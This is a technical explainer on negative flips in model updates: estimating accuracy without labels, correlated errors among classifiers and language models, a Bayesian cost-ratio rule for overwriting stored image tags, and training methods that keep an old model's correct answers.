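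The estimate assumes covariate shift, which means that pictures the software treats as alike, such as blurred ones, show the same mix of animals in the labelled collection as in the user's library. This may be false, even though a photograph of a dog shows a dog wherever someone stores it. The labelled collection must also include the kinds of picture she has, such as scanned prints of dogs.

Even when the assumption is correct, it lets her predict a gain but not guarantee one. If each of the 210 blurred pictures independently has a 60% chance of showing a cat, she can expect 42 more correct tags, with a standard deviation of about 14. There is still about a 0.1% chance that she ends up with fewer correct tags.

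### Three models that err independently

Labels also become less necessary if several models make unrelated errors. The idea goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), who wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain mistakes. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, their key assumption is that the answers are independent once the true label is fixed. For example, if a picture shows a dog, one model's mistake must not make another's more likely.

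A simple case shows how agreement can then reveal accuracy. Suppose there are two possible labels and each model is equally accurate on both. Two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Rearranging gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Suppose the old and new models agree on 74% of items, the old model and a third model on 62%, and the new model and the third on 66%. The left-hand side is then 0.48, 0.24 and 0.32 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two figures that involve the old model and dividing by the other one gives (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36 for the old model, so its accuracy is 80%. The same calculation gives 90% for the new model and 70% for the third.

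Accuracies of 20%, 10% and 30% would produce the same agreement as 80%, 90% and 70%, so one must also assume that most of the models are better than chance. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, make this assumption and extend the method to models that are more accurate on one label than the other. The error of their estimates shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items.

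An update supplies only two models, and their rate of agreement alone does not determine how accurate either one is. If they agree on 74% of items, the old model could be right on 80% and the new one on 90%, or the old model could be perfect and the new one right on 74%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) describes an exception that builds on work by Hui and Walter from 1980. Two sources of labels are enough to estimate accuracy if the items fall into two groups with different proportions of the true labels, and each source has the same error rates in both groups. The sources' errors must still be independent, a condition that successive versions of a model rarely meet. They often share training data and a design, and the two copies of ResNet-18 that Yan and colleagues trained failed on many of the same pictures.

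When models share errors, the formula wrongly counts their agreement on those errors as evidence of accuracy. Suppose the old and new models are each right on 80% of items but agree on 94%, because they mostly fail on the same items. A third model, right on 70%, errs independently of them and agrees with each on 62%. The formula then gives the old and new models an accuracy of about 97% and the third model about 63%. These figures are plausible enough that the user would have no reason to suspect they are wrong.

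Shared errors are common in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. On one set of tests, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. One pair of models from different companies matched on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Matches were more common between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined 498 combinations of a model pair and a data set, and found positively correlated errors in at least 89% of them.

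Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined the answers of 15 models, and the vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but finding the right answer among the 15 would have required labels.

Software can sometimes detect shared errors without labels, because these errors can make the formula give impossible results. In the last example, if the third model agreed with the new one on 66% of items instead of 62%, the formula would put the new model's accuracy at about 104%. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) develops tests of this kind and applies them to each group of three models in a set of four. A failed test rules out independence, but dependent models can pass, as the figures of 97% and 63% show.

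Analysts can also try to model the dependence, but even a model in which classifiers err in groups is in general not identifiable, meaning that different sets of accuracies can fit the same data (*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, 2015). It is better to find sources with little in common. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests algorithms that work on different principles or use different information. For a "beach" tag, the location stored with the picture might be such a source. Träuble and colleagues also rely on an independence assumption in their Bayesian rule for changing stored predictions.

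### Guarantees for training on unlabelled data

Some semi-supervised training methods have a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, which seems to contradict the proof that only "never change" is safe. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled items and many unlabelled ones. Adding unlabelled data can make the model worse, so researchers have looked for methods that never do worse than supervised training, which uses only the labelled items.

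Loog (2015), in *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification*, measures a model by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to the observed items and their labels. For each candidate model, the method imagines the labels for the unlabelled items that would make it look worst compared with the supervised model. It then chooses the candidate that does best under this pessimistic comparison:

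chosen model = the θ that maximises min over q of [L(θ, q) − L(θ_sup, q)]

Here θ is a candidate's settings, θ_sup the supervised model's settings, q the imagined labels and L the logarithm of the likelihood on all the training items. The supervised model is one of the candidates, and its difference from itself is zero, so the chosen model's worst-case difference cannot be negative. The chosen model's likelihood on the full training set is therefore at least as high as the supervised model's, whatever the true labels are. *Safe Semi-Supervised Learning of Sum-Product Networks* (Trapp, Madl and colleagues, 2017) extends the approach to a more complex kind of probabilistic model.

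This doesn't contradict the proof, because likelihood can rise while the number of correct answers falls. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the old model gives the correct one a probability of 51% on two pictures and 1% on a third. It gets two pictures right. A new model gives the correct labels 49%, 49% and 40%. It gets none right, but the probability it assigns to all three correct labels together is about 37 times as high.

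Loog observed this kind of divergence in experiments with linear discriminant analysis, which represents each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. Likelihood on the training set rose in all 16,000 runs on 16 data sets. The error rate usually fell too, but the average error rate on the training items rose on two data sets, one of spectrometer readings and one of heart scans. The user only cares whether her tags are right, but in this method the likelihood also reflects how well the model describes the items themselves, and unlabelled pictures can improve that description whatever they show.

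For many popular classifiers, even this weaker kind of safety is impossible. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning*, study classifiers that give each item a score whose sign determines the predicted label. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, written as +1 or −1, so it is large when the score strongly favours the correct label. Logistic regression and support vector machines both use losses that never rise as the margin grows.

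With such a loss function, raising an item's score lowers its loss if its label is +1, and increases its loss or leaves it unchanged if its label is −1. Suppose a semi-supervised classifier has different scores from the supervised one. Krijthe and Loog give every unlabelled item the label for which its change in score does not lower its loss. On the labelled items, the supervised classifier already has the lowest possible loss, and any other classifier does worse. With these labels, the semi-supervised classifier therefore has a higher total loss. The proof for stored predictions also works by choosing the labels that favour the existing model.

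Safe improvement is sometimes possible with a loss that rises again when the margin is too large, such as (1 − margin)². An item with a score of 3 has a loss of 4 if its label is +1 and 16 if its label is −1. Lowering the score to 2 reduces these losses to 1 and 9, so the loss falls whichever label is correct. But the score is still positive, so the classifier gives the same answer and the user gets no more correct tags. Krijthe and Loog acknowledge that such improvements may not be useful for classification, but add that classifiers trained with this loss often perform well in practice.

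Both results also compare the new model with one trained only on the labelled data and add up the loss over the whole training set. Even a guarantee about the number of correct answers in that set would allow accuracy on one person's items to fall if accuracy on the rest rose enough.

### Certifying an update from unlabelled traffic

A company that cares about average accuracy can do more with the disagreement rate. Balachandran's audit runs the old and new models side by side on incoming items and estimates how often they disagree. If the audit shows with high confidence that this rate is below the loss the company will tolerate, it certifies the update without any labels. Otherwise, it requests labels for a random sample of the disagreements.

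With a tolerance of one percentage point, the audit certified 56% of 1,672 test runs on harmless updates without any labels. In the 163 runs where the disagreement rate was above 1%, it needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for a method that labelled every item until it reached a verdict. The audit also flagged 651 of 660 runs on updates that lowered accuracy by at least two points, and none of the 2,406 runs on updates that did not lower it.

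The 56% depends on which updates Balachandran tested. Most changed only the final part of a classifier, and the median disagreement rate for each type of harmless update was 0.05% or less. Replacing one of Yan and colleagues' two classifiers with the other could not be certified at this tolerance without labels. Some of the fine-tuned language models in Balachandran's tests disagreed with their predecessors on up to 31% of items.

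An update meant to change many answers cannot pass a test that limits all changes. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, therefore have the developer declare in advance which kinds of input the update should affect. The audit then counts changed answers on all other inputs, which again requires no labels. In one test, an update intended for medical questions raised accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 points. But it changed 9.9% of the answers on those subjects, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong, which implies that the update corrected about 4.4% and broke about 3.3%.

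When Usama and Qadir trained updates to preserve the old model's answers on unlabelled questions, they could certify that at most 5% of answers outside the declared area had changed. This took a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled questions. The method did not work for open-ended chat. Processing an unchanged model's requests in different batches altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its replies, so a chatbot user who compares old and new replies will find differences even without an update.

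These certificates describe average traffic, so they can be correct even if all of one user's tags changed. If the models disagree on 0.5% of a million pictures, 5,000 tags change. Those could be all the tags of five users with 1,000 pictures each, and every new tag could be wrong. A certificate that average accuracy fell by less than one point would still be correct. Usama and Qadir similarly found that editing an individual fact in a model could appear to have little effect on average and still change every answer in one category.

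Balachandran's audit can assess groups separately, but only if the company defines them in advance. The company could treat each library as a group, but for the owner of the 1,000 pictures, the 60 disagreements exceed the 1% tolerance, so the audit would need labels that only she can provide. Losses can also accumulate over successive updates. Ten updates that each lower accuracy by 0.9 points would all be within the tolerance, but together they would lower it by 9 points.

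## The cost-ratio rule for changing stored predictions

No rule can guarantee the owner of those 1,000 pictures that she won't overwrite a correct tag with a wrong one. Software can still estimate which new tags are probably right and overwrite only the tags they would improve. Träuble and colleagues proposed a way to do this for what they call the Prediction Update Problem, in which someone has a large unlabelled collection with a stored prediction for each item, and better models keep coming out. For each new model, the owner has to choose which items to run it on and whether to overwrite the stored prediction when the new one differs. The aims are higher accuracy, few new errors and little computation.

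The method treats each model's answer as evidence about the correct label, much as a doctor might combine several imperfect tests for the same disease.

### Turning tags into probabilities

The software keeps a probability for every possible label of every picture:

1. At the start, all labels are equally likely. With ten classes, each has a probability of 10%.
2. The provider tests each model on labelled pictures from elsewhere and records the results in a confusion matrix. For each correct label, the matrix gives the share of pictures that receive each possible tag. It might show, for example, that a model tags 3% of cat pictures "dog".
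3. When a model tags one of the owner's pictures, the software applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each label by the matrix entry for this tag under that label, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.
4. When the next model arrives, these results are the new starting point, so the software doesn't have to store earlier tags.

A confusion matrix for ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a million entries, too many to estimate well from 25,000 labelled pictures. In their main tests, Träuble and colleagues therefore measured only each model's accuracy on each class and assumed that its errors were spread evenly over the other classes.

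Multiplying the evidence from successive models also assumes that the models err independently for a given correct label. Dawid and Skene made the same assumption, but the provider takes each model's error rates from labelled data and doesn't have to infer them from agreement, as they did.

Suppose there are ten classes. An old model is right on 80% of pictures in every class, and two newer ones are right on 90%. The old model tags a picture "cat" and both newer ones tag it "dog". The last column gives the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely:

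| Latest tag | Cat | Dog | Other eight labels together | Odds of dog against cat | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" from the old model | 80% | 2.2% | 17.8% | 0.03 | 1.36 |
| "Dog" from the second model | 28.8% | 64.8% | 6.4% | 2.25 | 1.37 |
| "Dog" from the third model | 0.5% | 99.3% | 0.1% | 182 | 0.07 |

Entropy determines which pictures to re-run when the owner can't re-run them all. With a budget of 10%, the software runs the new model on the tenth of the collection with the highest entropy. This picture might qualify after the first or second tag, but probably not after the third. An ambiguous picture can take up part of the budget repeatedly. Träuble and colleagues give the example of a vegetable that could be either a zucchini or a cucumber, and further models may never settle which it is.

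### Three rules for overwriting a tag

Träuble and colleagues tested three decision rules. MaxBelief always stores the most probable label, so the tag changes to "dog" after the second model. MaxBeliefMinEntropy stores the most probable label only if the entropy has fallen. Here the second model raises the entropy slightly, so the tag stays "cat" until the third model.

CostRatio takes the unequal costs of flips into account. After the second model, changing "cat" to "dog" has a 64.8% chance of correcting the tag and a 28.8% chance of breaking it. In the remaining cases both tags are wrong, and the rule assigns no cost to the change. At a cost ratio of r, the change pays when 64.8% exceeds r × 28.8%. In general, the software overwrites a stored label only if

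probability that the new label is right ÷ probability that the stored label is right > r

This is the earlier break-even condition applied to a single picture. When errors are spread evenly, the number of classes cancels out, and the odds after the second model are

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8) = 2.25

The software therefore changes the tag at a cost ratio of 2 but not at 5.

The rule compares only two labels, so it can store one that is probably wrong. If "dog" has a probability of 30%, "cat" has 2% and the rest is spread over other animals, the odds of "dog" over "cat" are 15 to 1. The software would change "cat" to "dog" even at a cost ratio of 10, although there is a 70% chance that the picture shows something other than a dog. An owner who finds such changes disruptive could assign them a cost, which Träuble and colleagues say is easy to include in the rule.

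At high cost ratios, a single new model can rarely change an old tag. To replace the tag of an 80%-accurate model in this example, a new model would have to be more than 88.9% accurate at a ratio of 2, 95.2% at 5 and 97.6% at 10. The software usually has to wait until a second new model agrees with the first.

That second agreement then multiplies the odds by 81, because with ten classes a 90%-accurate model gives the correct tag 90% of the time and any particular wrong tag about 1.1% of the time. This factor is justified only if the third model's errors are independent of the earlier models' errors. Suppose the third model is right on 97% of the pictures that the second gets right, and repeats the second model's wrong tag on 60% of the pictures that it gets wrong. The third model can still be 90% accurate overall, but its "dog" now multiplies the odds by only 0.97/0.60, or about 1.6. The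 true odds are then about 3.6, too low to justify a change at a cost ratio of 5, but the software calculates odds of 182 and changes the tag even at a ratio of 10.

### Tests with 17 successive models

To simulate a long series of updates, Träuble and colleagues released 17 published image classifiers to the software in order of accuracy, from 56.5% to 79.2% on ImageNet. They used half of the 50,000 validation pictures to estimate the confusion matrices and treated the other half as the private collection. The software had no access to the private half's labels, which the researchers used only to count flips afterwards.

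The table shows the results after 16 updates. The last column, calculated from the published totals, gives the number of positive flips minus twice the number of negative flips, which is the score for an owner with a cost ratio of 2.

| Policy | Share re-run at each update | Final accuracy | Negative flips | Positive flips per negative flip | Score at a cost ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
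| Always replace | 100% | 79.2% | 24,214 | 1.2 | −18,500 |
| Majority vote of all models so far | 100% | 78.9% | 7,352 | 1.8 | −1,800 |
| MaxBelief | 100% | 77.1% | 4,378 | 2.2 | +700 |
| MaxBeliefMinEntropy | 100% | 77.3% | 3,057 | 2.7 | +2,100 |
| CostRatio set to 2 | 100% | 77.1% | 3,368 | 2.5 | +1,800 |
| CostRatio set to 5 | 100% | 77.1% | 2,520 | 3.0 | +2,600 |
| CostRatio set to 10 | 100% | 77.0% | 2,112 | 3.4 | +3,000 |
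| CostRatio set to 10 | 30% | 77.9% | 1,517 | 4.5 | +3,800 |
| CostRatio set to 10 | 10% | 75.2% | 515 | 10.1 | +4,100 |

When every picture was re-run, CostRatio set to 10 prevented 91% of the negative flips caused by always replacing stored tags, but lowered final accuracy by 2.2 points. Always replacing turned about 6% of all tags from correct to wrong at each update. At a cost ratio of 2, always replacing was a net loss, even though it raised accuracy by 22.7 points over the series of updates.

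That loss depends on counting every flip. Always replacing also caused about 29,900 positive flips, and many of the positive and negative flips must have been the same tags changing back and forth. An owner who never searched the collection between updates would prefer always replacing, because it left the most correct tags.

The tests also included a hypothetical policy with access to the labels, which changes a tag only when the new one is correct. It reached 91.2% accuracy, because at least one of the 17 models was right on that share of pictures. For many of the pictures that the realistic policies got wrong, then, at least one model had predicted the correct tag, but the software had no reliable way to identify it.

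Träuble and colleagues also ran a harder test on 18,547 pictures from ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object with more realistic variation than ImageNet. They kept the confusion matrices from ImageNet. Always replacing the stored predictions raised accuracy from about 8% to 31.9% and caused 16,669 negative flips. CostRatio set to 10 reached 28.7% with 1,084 negative flips. When the software re-ran only a tenth of the pictures each time, negative flips fell to 122, but accuracy reached only 17.2%. The old model was wrong on more than nine pictures in ten, so protecting its predictions left many errors uncorrected.

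CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, resembles a product that already works well, because its 12 models were all about 93% to 95% accurate. Träuble and colleagues suggest that such small, frequent improvements may be more realistic. On 5,000 pictures, always replacing the stored prediction ended at 94.7% accuracy with 1,418 negative flips, while CostRatio set to 10 ended at 96.0% with 112. The cautious rule was also more accurate, probably because no model was much worse than the others and combining their answers cancelled some errors.

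In a further ImageNet test, the models arrived in random order, so some updates were worse than what they replaced. The Bayesian rules still raised accuracy and caused far fewer negative flips. Always replacing the stored predictions gives the accuracy of the last model to arrive, even if an earlier model was better.

### A check on the probabilities

With CostRatio set to 10, the software changes a tag only if it calculates that the new label is more than ten times as likely to be right as the stored one. If these probabilities were well calibrated, positive flips should outnumber negative flips by more than ten to one. Träuble and colleagues do not report this check, but the published totals allow it.

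When every picture was re-run, the ratio on ImageNet was 3.4, which is below the minimum. At a setting of 5 it was 3.0, also below the minimum, and at a setting of 2 it was 2.5, which passes. With thousands of flips, the shortfalls are far too large to be chance. The software greatly overestimated how safe many of the changes were.

An owner who chose a setting of 10 because she valued one old correct tag as much as ten new ones would have been worse off by her own standard, because the 2,112 broken tags outweighed the 7,200 or so corrections. Another hint of the same problem in the table is that the score at a cost ratio of 2 was higher with the rule set to 10 than with the rule set to 2.

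When the software re-ran only 10% of the pictures at each update, the ratios at settings of 2, 5 and 10 were 5.2, 7.7 and 10.1. All three meet the minimum, but that doesn't show that the probabilities were accurate. With 1,000 classes, evenly spread errors and each model's average accuracy, a tag from the least accurate model multiplies the odds of its label by about 1,300, and one from the most accurate model by about 3,800. One new tag therefore can't outweigh one old tag by more than about 3 to 1, but two new tags that agree raise the odds above 1,000 to 1. Accuracy varies by class, so some changes will have had odds in between. The software probably gave most changes odds of hundreds or thousands to one of helping rather than hurting, but in practice about ten helped for every one that hurt.

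These numbers also explain why the three settings gave such similar results. If each model were equally accurate on every class, hardly any pictures would have odds between 5 and 10, so the settings of 5 and 10 would lead to almost the same decisions.

Extra evidence even made the results worse. MaxBelief reached 78.1% when the software re-ran the most uncertain 30% of pictures each time, but only 77.1% when it re-ran all of them. With accurate probabilities, more evidence should improve results on average. Träuble and colleagues attributed the decline to errors in the calculated probabilities.

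### Where the overconfidence comes from

One possible source is the assumption that errors are spread evenly. A model that mislabels a picture of a husky is much more likely to tag it "wolf" than "teapot". Suppose a model is 90% accurate on both animals, and half of its errors on huskies are "wolf". Its "wolf" tag should multiply the odds of wolf against husky by 0.9/0.05 = 18. With 1,000 classes, the software multiplies them by almost 9,000 because it assumes evenly spread errors.

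The rule at a setting of 10 did better when the researchers estimated complete confusion matrices for ImageNet. With every picture re-run, negative flips fell from 2,112 to 1,023, final accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.2%, and the number of positive flips per negative flip rose from 3.4 to 6.3.

The improvement may come partly from lower confidence, as well as from better knowledge of which classes a model tends to confuse. The researchers had only about 25 labelled pictures per class, so they added one to every count to avoid zeros, which by itself made the software much less confident. If a model got 20 of a class's 25 pictures right and never gave that tag to pictures of some other class, the counts become 21 and 1. The tag then multiplies the odds between the two classes by 21, whereas the simpler method would have multiplied them by about 4,000.

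CIFAR-10 helps separate the possible causes. With ten classes and about 500 labelled pictures of each, a complete matrix is easy to estimate, and adding one to each count makes almost no difference. But at a setting of 10, complete matrices raised the number of positive flips per negative flip only from 2.3 to 2.4. The error rates came from the same collection, so a mismatch between collections can't explain the shortfall either. This suggests that the models share mistakes. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on the same data probably don't err independently, and describe the independence assumption as an approximation that keeps the calculation manageable.

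Newer models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the sentences were logically related. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, their answers are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent answers. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

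All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, or odds of about 10 to 1. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous, or about 10,000 to 1. The ImageNet test showed the same kind of gap.

Kohli also tried weighting the models by accuracy and using Dawid and Skene's method. These methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared mistakes, even with access to the correct answers. Difficult items explained only a small part of the loss. The best single model matched the whole panel on one set of sentences and was better on two others. Similarly, the last ImageNet model was more accurate than any combination that re-ran every picture.

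Shared mistakes and uneven errors reinforce each other, because models often get the same item wrong in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### What the rule leaves out about one user

The only information the calculation uses about a picture is the tags it has received. Two pictures with the same history of tags get the same probabilities and the same decision, even if one is a sharp digital photo and the other a faded scan. The owner of scanned prints therefore gets no special protection from a model that does badly on scans. The provider could estimate a separate confusion matrix for scans only if it had labelled scans.

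The matrices also come from other people's pictures. For ObjectNet, the software used error rates from ImageNet. The last model was right on 79% of ImageNet pictures and 32% of ObjectNet pictures.

This kind of mismatch can occur even under covariate shift, which Träuble and colleagues assume. In the earlier example with blurred pets, the old model tagged every blurred picture "dog", so it was right on 70% of the cats in the labelled collection. Under covariate shift, the owner's library contains 70 clear cats and 126 blurred ones, and the old model is right on only 36% of the cats there. Under label shift, the confusion matrix carries over to her library.

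Under label shift, however, starting with equal probabilities can produce the wrong odds. The new model tags the 210 blurred pictures "cat". The software calculates odds of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 in favour of "cat" from the labelled collection, so MaxBelief would overwrite all 210 tags. But in a library with nine dogs for every cat, the true odds are 1.5/9, or one to six, and overwriting the tags would cause the 15-point loss calculated earlier.

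The owner could prevent this by telling the software that about nine in ten of her pet photos are of dogs, which wouldn't require her to label any of them. Träuble and colleagues suggest replacing the equal starting probabilities with estimates like this of how common each class is. This is one of the few ways the method could take account of an individual user, but their main tests didn't use it.

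The researchers also pooled the flips from all pictures, so the tests didn't measure how individual users fared. If the 25,000 ImageNet pictures had come from 500 people with 50 each, the average person would have had about 48 negative flips over 16 updates with always replacing, and about four with CostRatio set to 10 and every picture re-run. The totals don't show how evenly the flips would have been spread across people. A tag can go from right to wrong at most eight times in 16 updates, so the 24,214 negative flips from always replacing could have fallen on as few as 3,027 pictures.

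### Later work on choosing between answers

Träuble and colleagues used only each model's chosen tag, because the confidence scores of neural networks are often unreliable. Sheng and Lu found that confidence was more useful for detecting negative flips in some updates than in others, so adding it to the cost-ratio rule might help with one update and do almost nothing for the next.

Another response to overconfidence is to count actual losses on labelled examples instead of relying on the calculated odds. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) does this for a related problem. A model answers multiple-choice questions about pictures, and some questions have no correct option. A second program scores how answerable each question seems and replaces the model's answer with "none of the above" if the score is low. This can remove a correct answer as well as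 a bad guess.

With the usual cut-off of 50%, the program destroyed 298 of the model's 4,907 correct answers. Zhang kept the same scores but used a separate set of labelled questions to find the strictest cut-off that destroyed no correct answers there. On the test questions, this cut-off also destroyed none, and the share of unanswerable questions handled correctly rose from 54.6% to 61.9%. When Zhang allowed the cut-off to destroy up to 0.5% of answers on the labelled set, the program destroyed eight correct answers in the test and handled 74.1% of unanswerable questions correctly.

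A photo company could calibrate CostRatio in a similar way. It would apply the rule to labelled pictures, group the changes by their calculated odds, and count how many tags the changes in each group corrected and broke. It would then overwrite private tags only in the ranges of odds where corrections outnumbered breakages by the required ratio. If changes with calculated odds of 1,000 to 1 corrected ten tags for every one they broke, the company would treat those odds as 10 to 1.

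This corrects for both shared mistakes and uneven errors, because the counts include the effects of both. But the results apply only to pictures like the labelled ones. Zhang proves that, with the cut-off that lost no correct answers on 183 groups of related questions, the chance of losing any in one new group is at most 1 in 184. The proof assumes that the new group comes from the same source as the others. One person's library is not a random sample of the company's labelled pictures, so the owner of the scanned prints couldn't rely on that figure.

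## Other update rules and the information they need

The cost-ratio rule determines which of a new model's answers to store, without changing the model. A provider can also act earlier, by training the new model to stay correct on the inputs the old one got right, or leave the decision to users, who can keep an old version or check the changes themselves. These approaches need different information, and only some of them protect an individual user.

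### Training a model to keep old successes

Training minimises a loss L, which is high for an item when the model gives its correct answer a low probability. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

L_c = L + λD

D equals L on items that the old model got right and zero on all others, and the developer chooses λ. The loss on an item that the old model got right is therefore weighted by 1 + λ. If L counted errors, a λ of 1 would give a cost ratio of 2. In their tests on predicting reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, a moderate λ preserved more of the old model's correct predictions with little loss of performance, while a high λ reduced performance more.

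The same penalty was less effective on images. When Yan and colleagues applied it to the second of two ResNet-18 networks, the negative flip rate on ImageNet fell only from 6.4% to 5.7%. On iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of plants and animals, the rate rose from 7.8% to 11.1%. They struggled to find a penalty weight that was large enough to help but did not make the network memorise its training pictures.

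Their own method, positive-congruent training, pulls the new model's outputs towards the old model's on every training picture, and six times as strongly on pictures the old model got right. This cut the ImageNet rate to about 2.4%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. Applying the pull only to pictures the old model got right worked much less well, apparently because the new model has to learn the old one's general behaviour before it can reproduce its correct answers.

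Imitating the old model also reduces the number of errors the new model corrects. In the upgrade from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, positive-congruent training lowered negative flips from 4.9% of pictures to 2.9%, but the published error rates imply that positive flips also fell, from 9.3% to 6.6%. The method lost about 1.35 corrections for each breakage it prevented, so it benefits only users whose cost ratio is above 1.35. Yan and colleagues avoided this trade-off by averaging the outputs of 16 networks for each version, which reduced both errors and flips but required 16 times as much computation per prediction.

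Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, leave the training objective alone. They continue training the old model on the enlarged data set, then mix the internal weights from before and after:

mixed weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

This method cut the negative flip rate on requests to a voice assistant from 3.3% to 1.4% with no loss of accuracy. It did not help when the update added a fourth topic to a news article classifier. The method works only if the two sets of weights are close together, so the new model has to start from the old one. Its advantage is that the provider can change α after training and could in principle offer users several settings. A user would still need labels to find out which setting suited her.

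For language models, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits a general model to one task. The method starts with the new model's adapter and trains it further on the task's correct answers. Training also pulls the adapted model's predictions towards the new model's wherever it predicts the next piece of text correctly, and towards the old model's wherever it fails.

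When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, an ordinary update changed 10.3% of answers from right to wrong (negative flips) and 10.4% from wrong to right. With the MUSCLE adapter, these figures were 6.1% and 12.9%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from both models. It helped far less when the new model was much better than the old one. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, accuracy on school mathematics was 27% with the adapter and 30% without it, and the adapter barely reduced negative flips. Phi 1 had solved only 3% of the problems, so the adapter had little useful knowledge to draw from it.

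In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (AAAI 2026), Ricci and colleagues deal with updates that add new classes. During training, they add a fixed amount to the scores of the new classes, so the model needs stronger evidence to recognise an old class. When they remove this amount after training, the old classes keep wider margins. They also pull the model towards both the old model and an ordinary new one trained on all the classes.

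| Method | Update and test | Negative flips, as a share of all items | Accuracy of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on new errors | ResNet-18 trained again, ImageNet | 6.4% → 5.7% | 69.7% → 70.7% |
| Positive-congruent training | ResNet-18 trained again, ImageNet | 6.4% → 2.4% | 69.7% → 69.5% |
| Weight interpolation | More training data, voice-assistant requests | 3.3% → 1.4% | 83.4% → 83.4% |
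| MUSCLE | Llama 1 to 2, plausible continuations | 10.3% → 6.1% | 72.9% → 79.5% |
| MUSCLE | Phi 1.5 to 2, plausible continuations | 3.1% → 3.3% | 78.0% → 77.9% |
| Margin-preserving training | 500 to 1,000 classes, ImageNet | 9.2% → 6.0% | 67.1% → 65.9% |
| Margin-preserving training | 50 to 100 classes, CIFAR-100 | 14.0% → 9.3% | 60.9% → 61.4% |

The arrows compare an ordinary update with one that uses the method. For margin-preserving training, flips are reported as a share of items in the old classes, while accuracy covers all classes.

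All these methods need labels from somebody, and they lower a rate pooled over many people's items. A particular user can still end up worse off, sometimes because of the method itself. On ImageNet, margin-preserving training cut the error rate on the 500 old classes from 28.4% to 25.5%, but the published figures imply that it raised the rate on the 500 new classes from 37.4% to 42.8%. Users who mostly photograph things in the new classes would have had fewer errors with the ordinary update.

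Some developers set a limit on negative flips during training, as Zhang notes in a short survey of such methods. Even a limit of zero would apply only to the items that the developer checks. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* that training with a constraint against new errors is statistically consistent, meaning that as the number of examples n grows, the result approaches the best model that satisfies the constraint, at the usual rate of 1/√n. The proof assumes that the training and test items come from the same distribution, which one person's library may not match.

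### Penalties fitted to one person

Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a diagnostic model's accuracy on all moles from 70% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on face moles to 60%. A general penalty on new errors helps this doctor little if few of the moles in the data are on faces. Martinez and colleagues therefore give extra weight to errors on the user's own past items.

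The researchers tested the idea on two sets of records from online learning, with ten students in each. The model predicted whether a student would answer a question correctly. For each student, they tried several ways of weighting personal and pooled records, then kept the one that worked best on a part of that student's records set aside for this choice. They scored each method by the area under a curve that plots predictive performance against compatibility with the old model.

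Personalising the penalty improved this score by an average of 23% in one set and 21% in the other, and by more than 300% for one student. The median improvements were much smaller, at about 10% and 4%, and three of the ten students in each set did worse than with the general penalty. A personalised penalty can therefore also improve the average score while leaving some individuals worse off.

Students whose records differed most from the pooled data tended to benefit more, which is encouraging for someone with an unusual photo library, such as one made up of scanned prints. But each student had between 115 and 834 past answers, all with known results, and training on a student's own records alone did great harm to some students with short histories. The researchers also shuffled each history before dividing it, because the method needs a person's future items to resemble the past ones. A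 photo owner with private pictures starts with no labelled history, so she would have to supply the labels, and her phone would have to do the training.

### Keeping an old version

A user can avoid new errors by refusing the update, if the provider allows it. This needs no labels, but it preserves every old error. In the series of 17 ImageNet classifiers, an owner who kept the first model's tags would have missed the entire 22.7-point gain.

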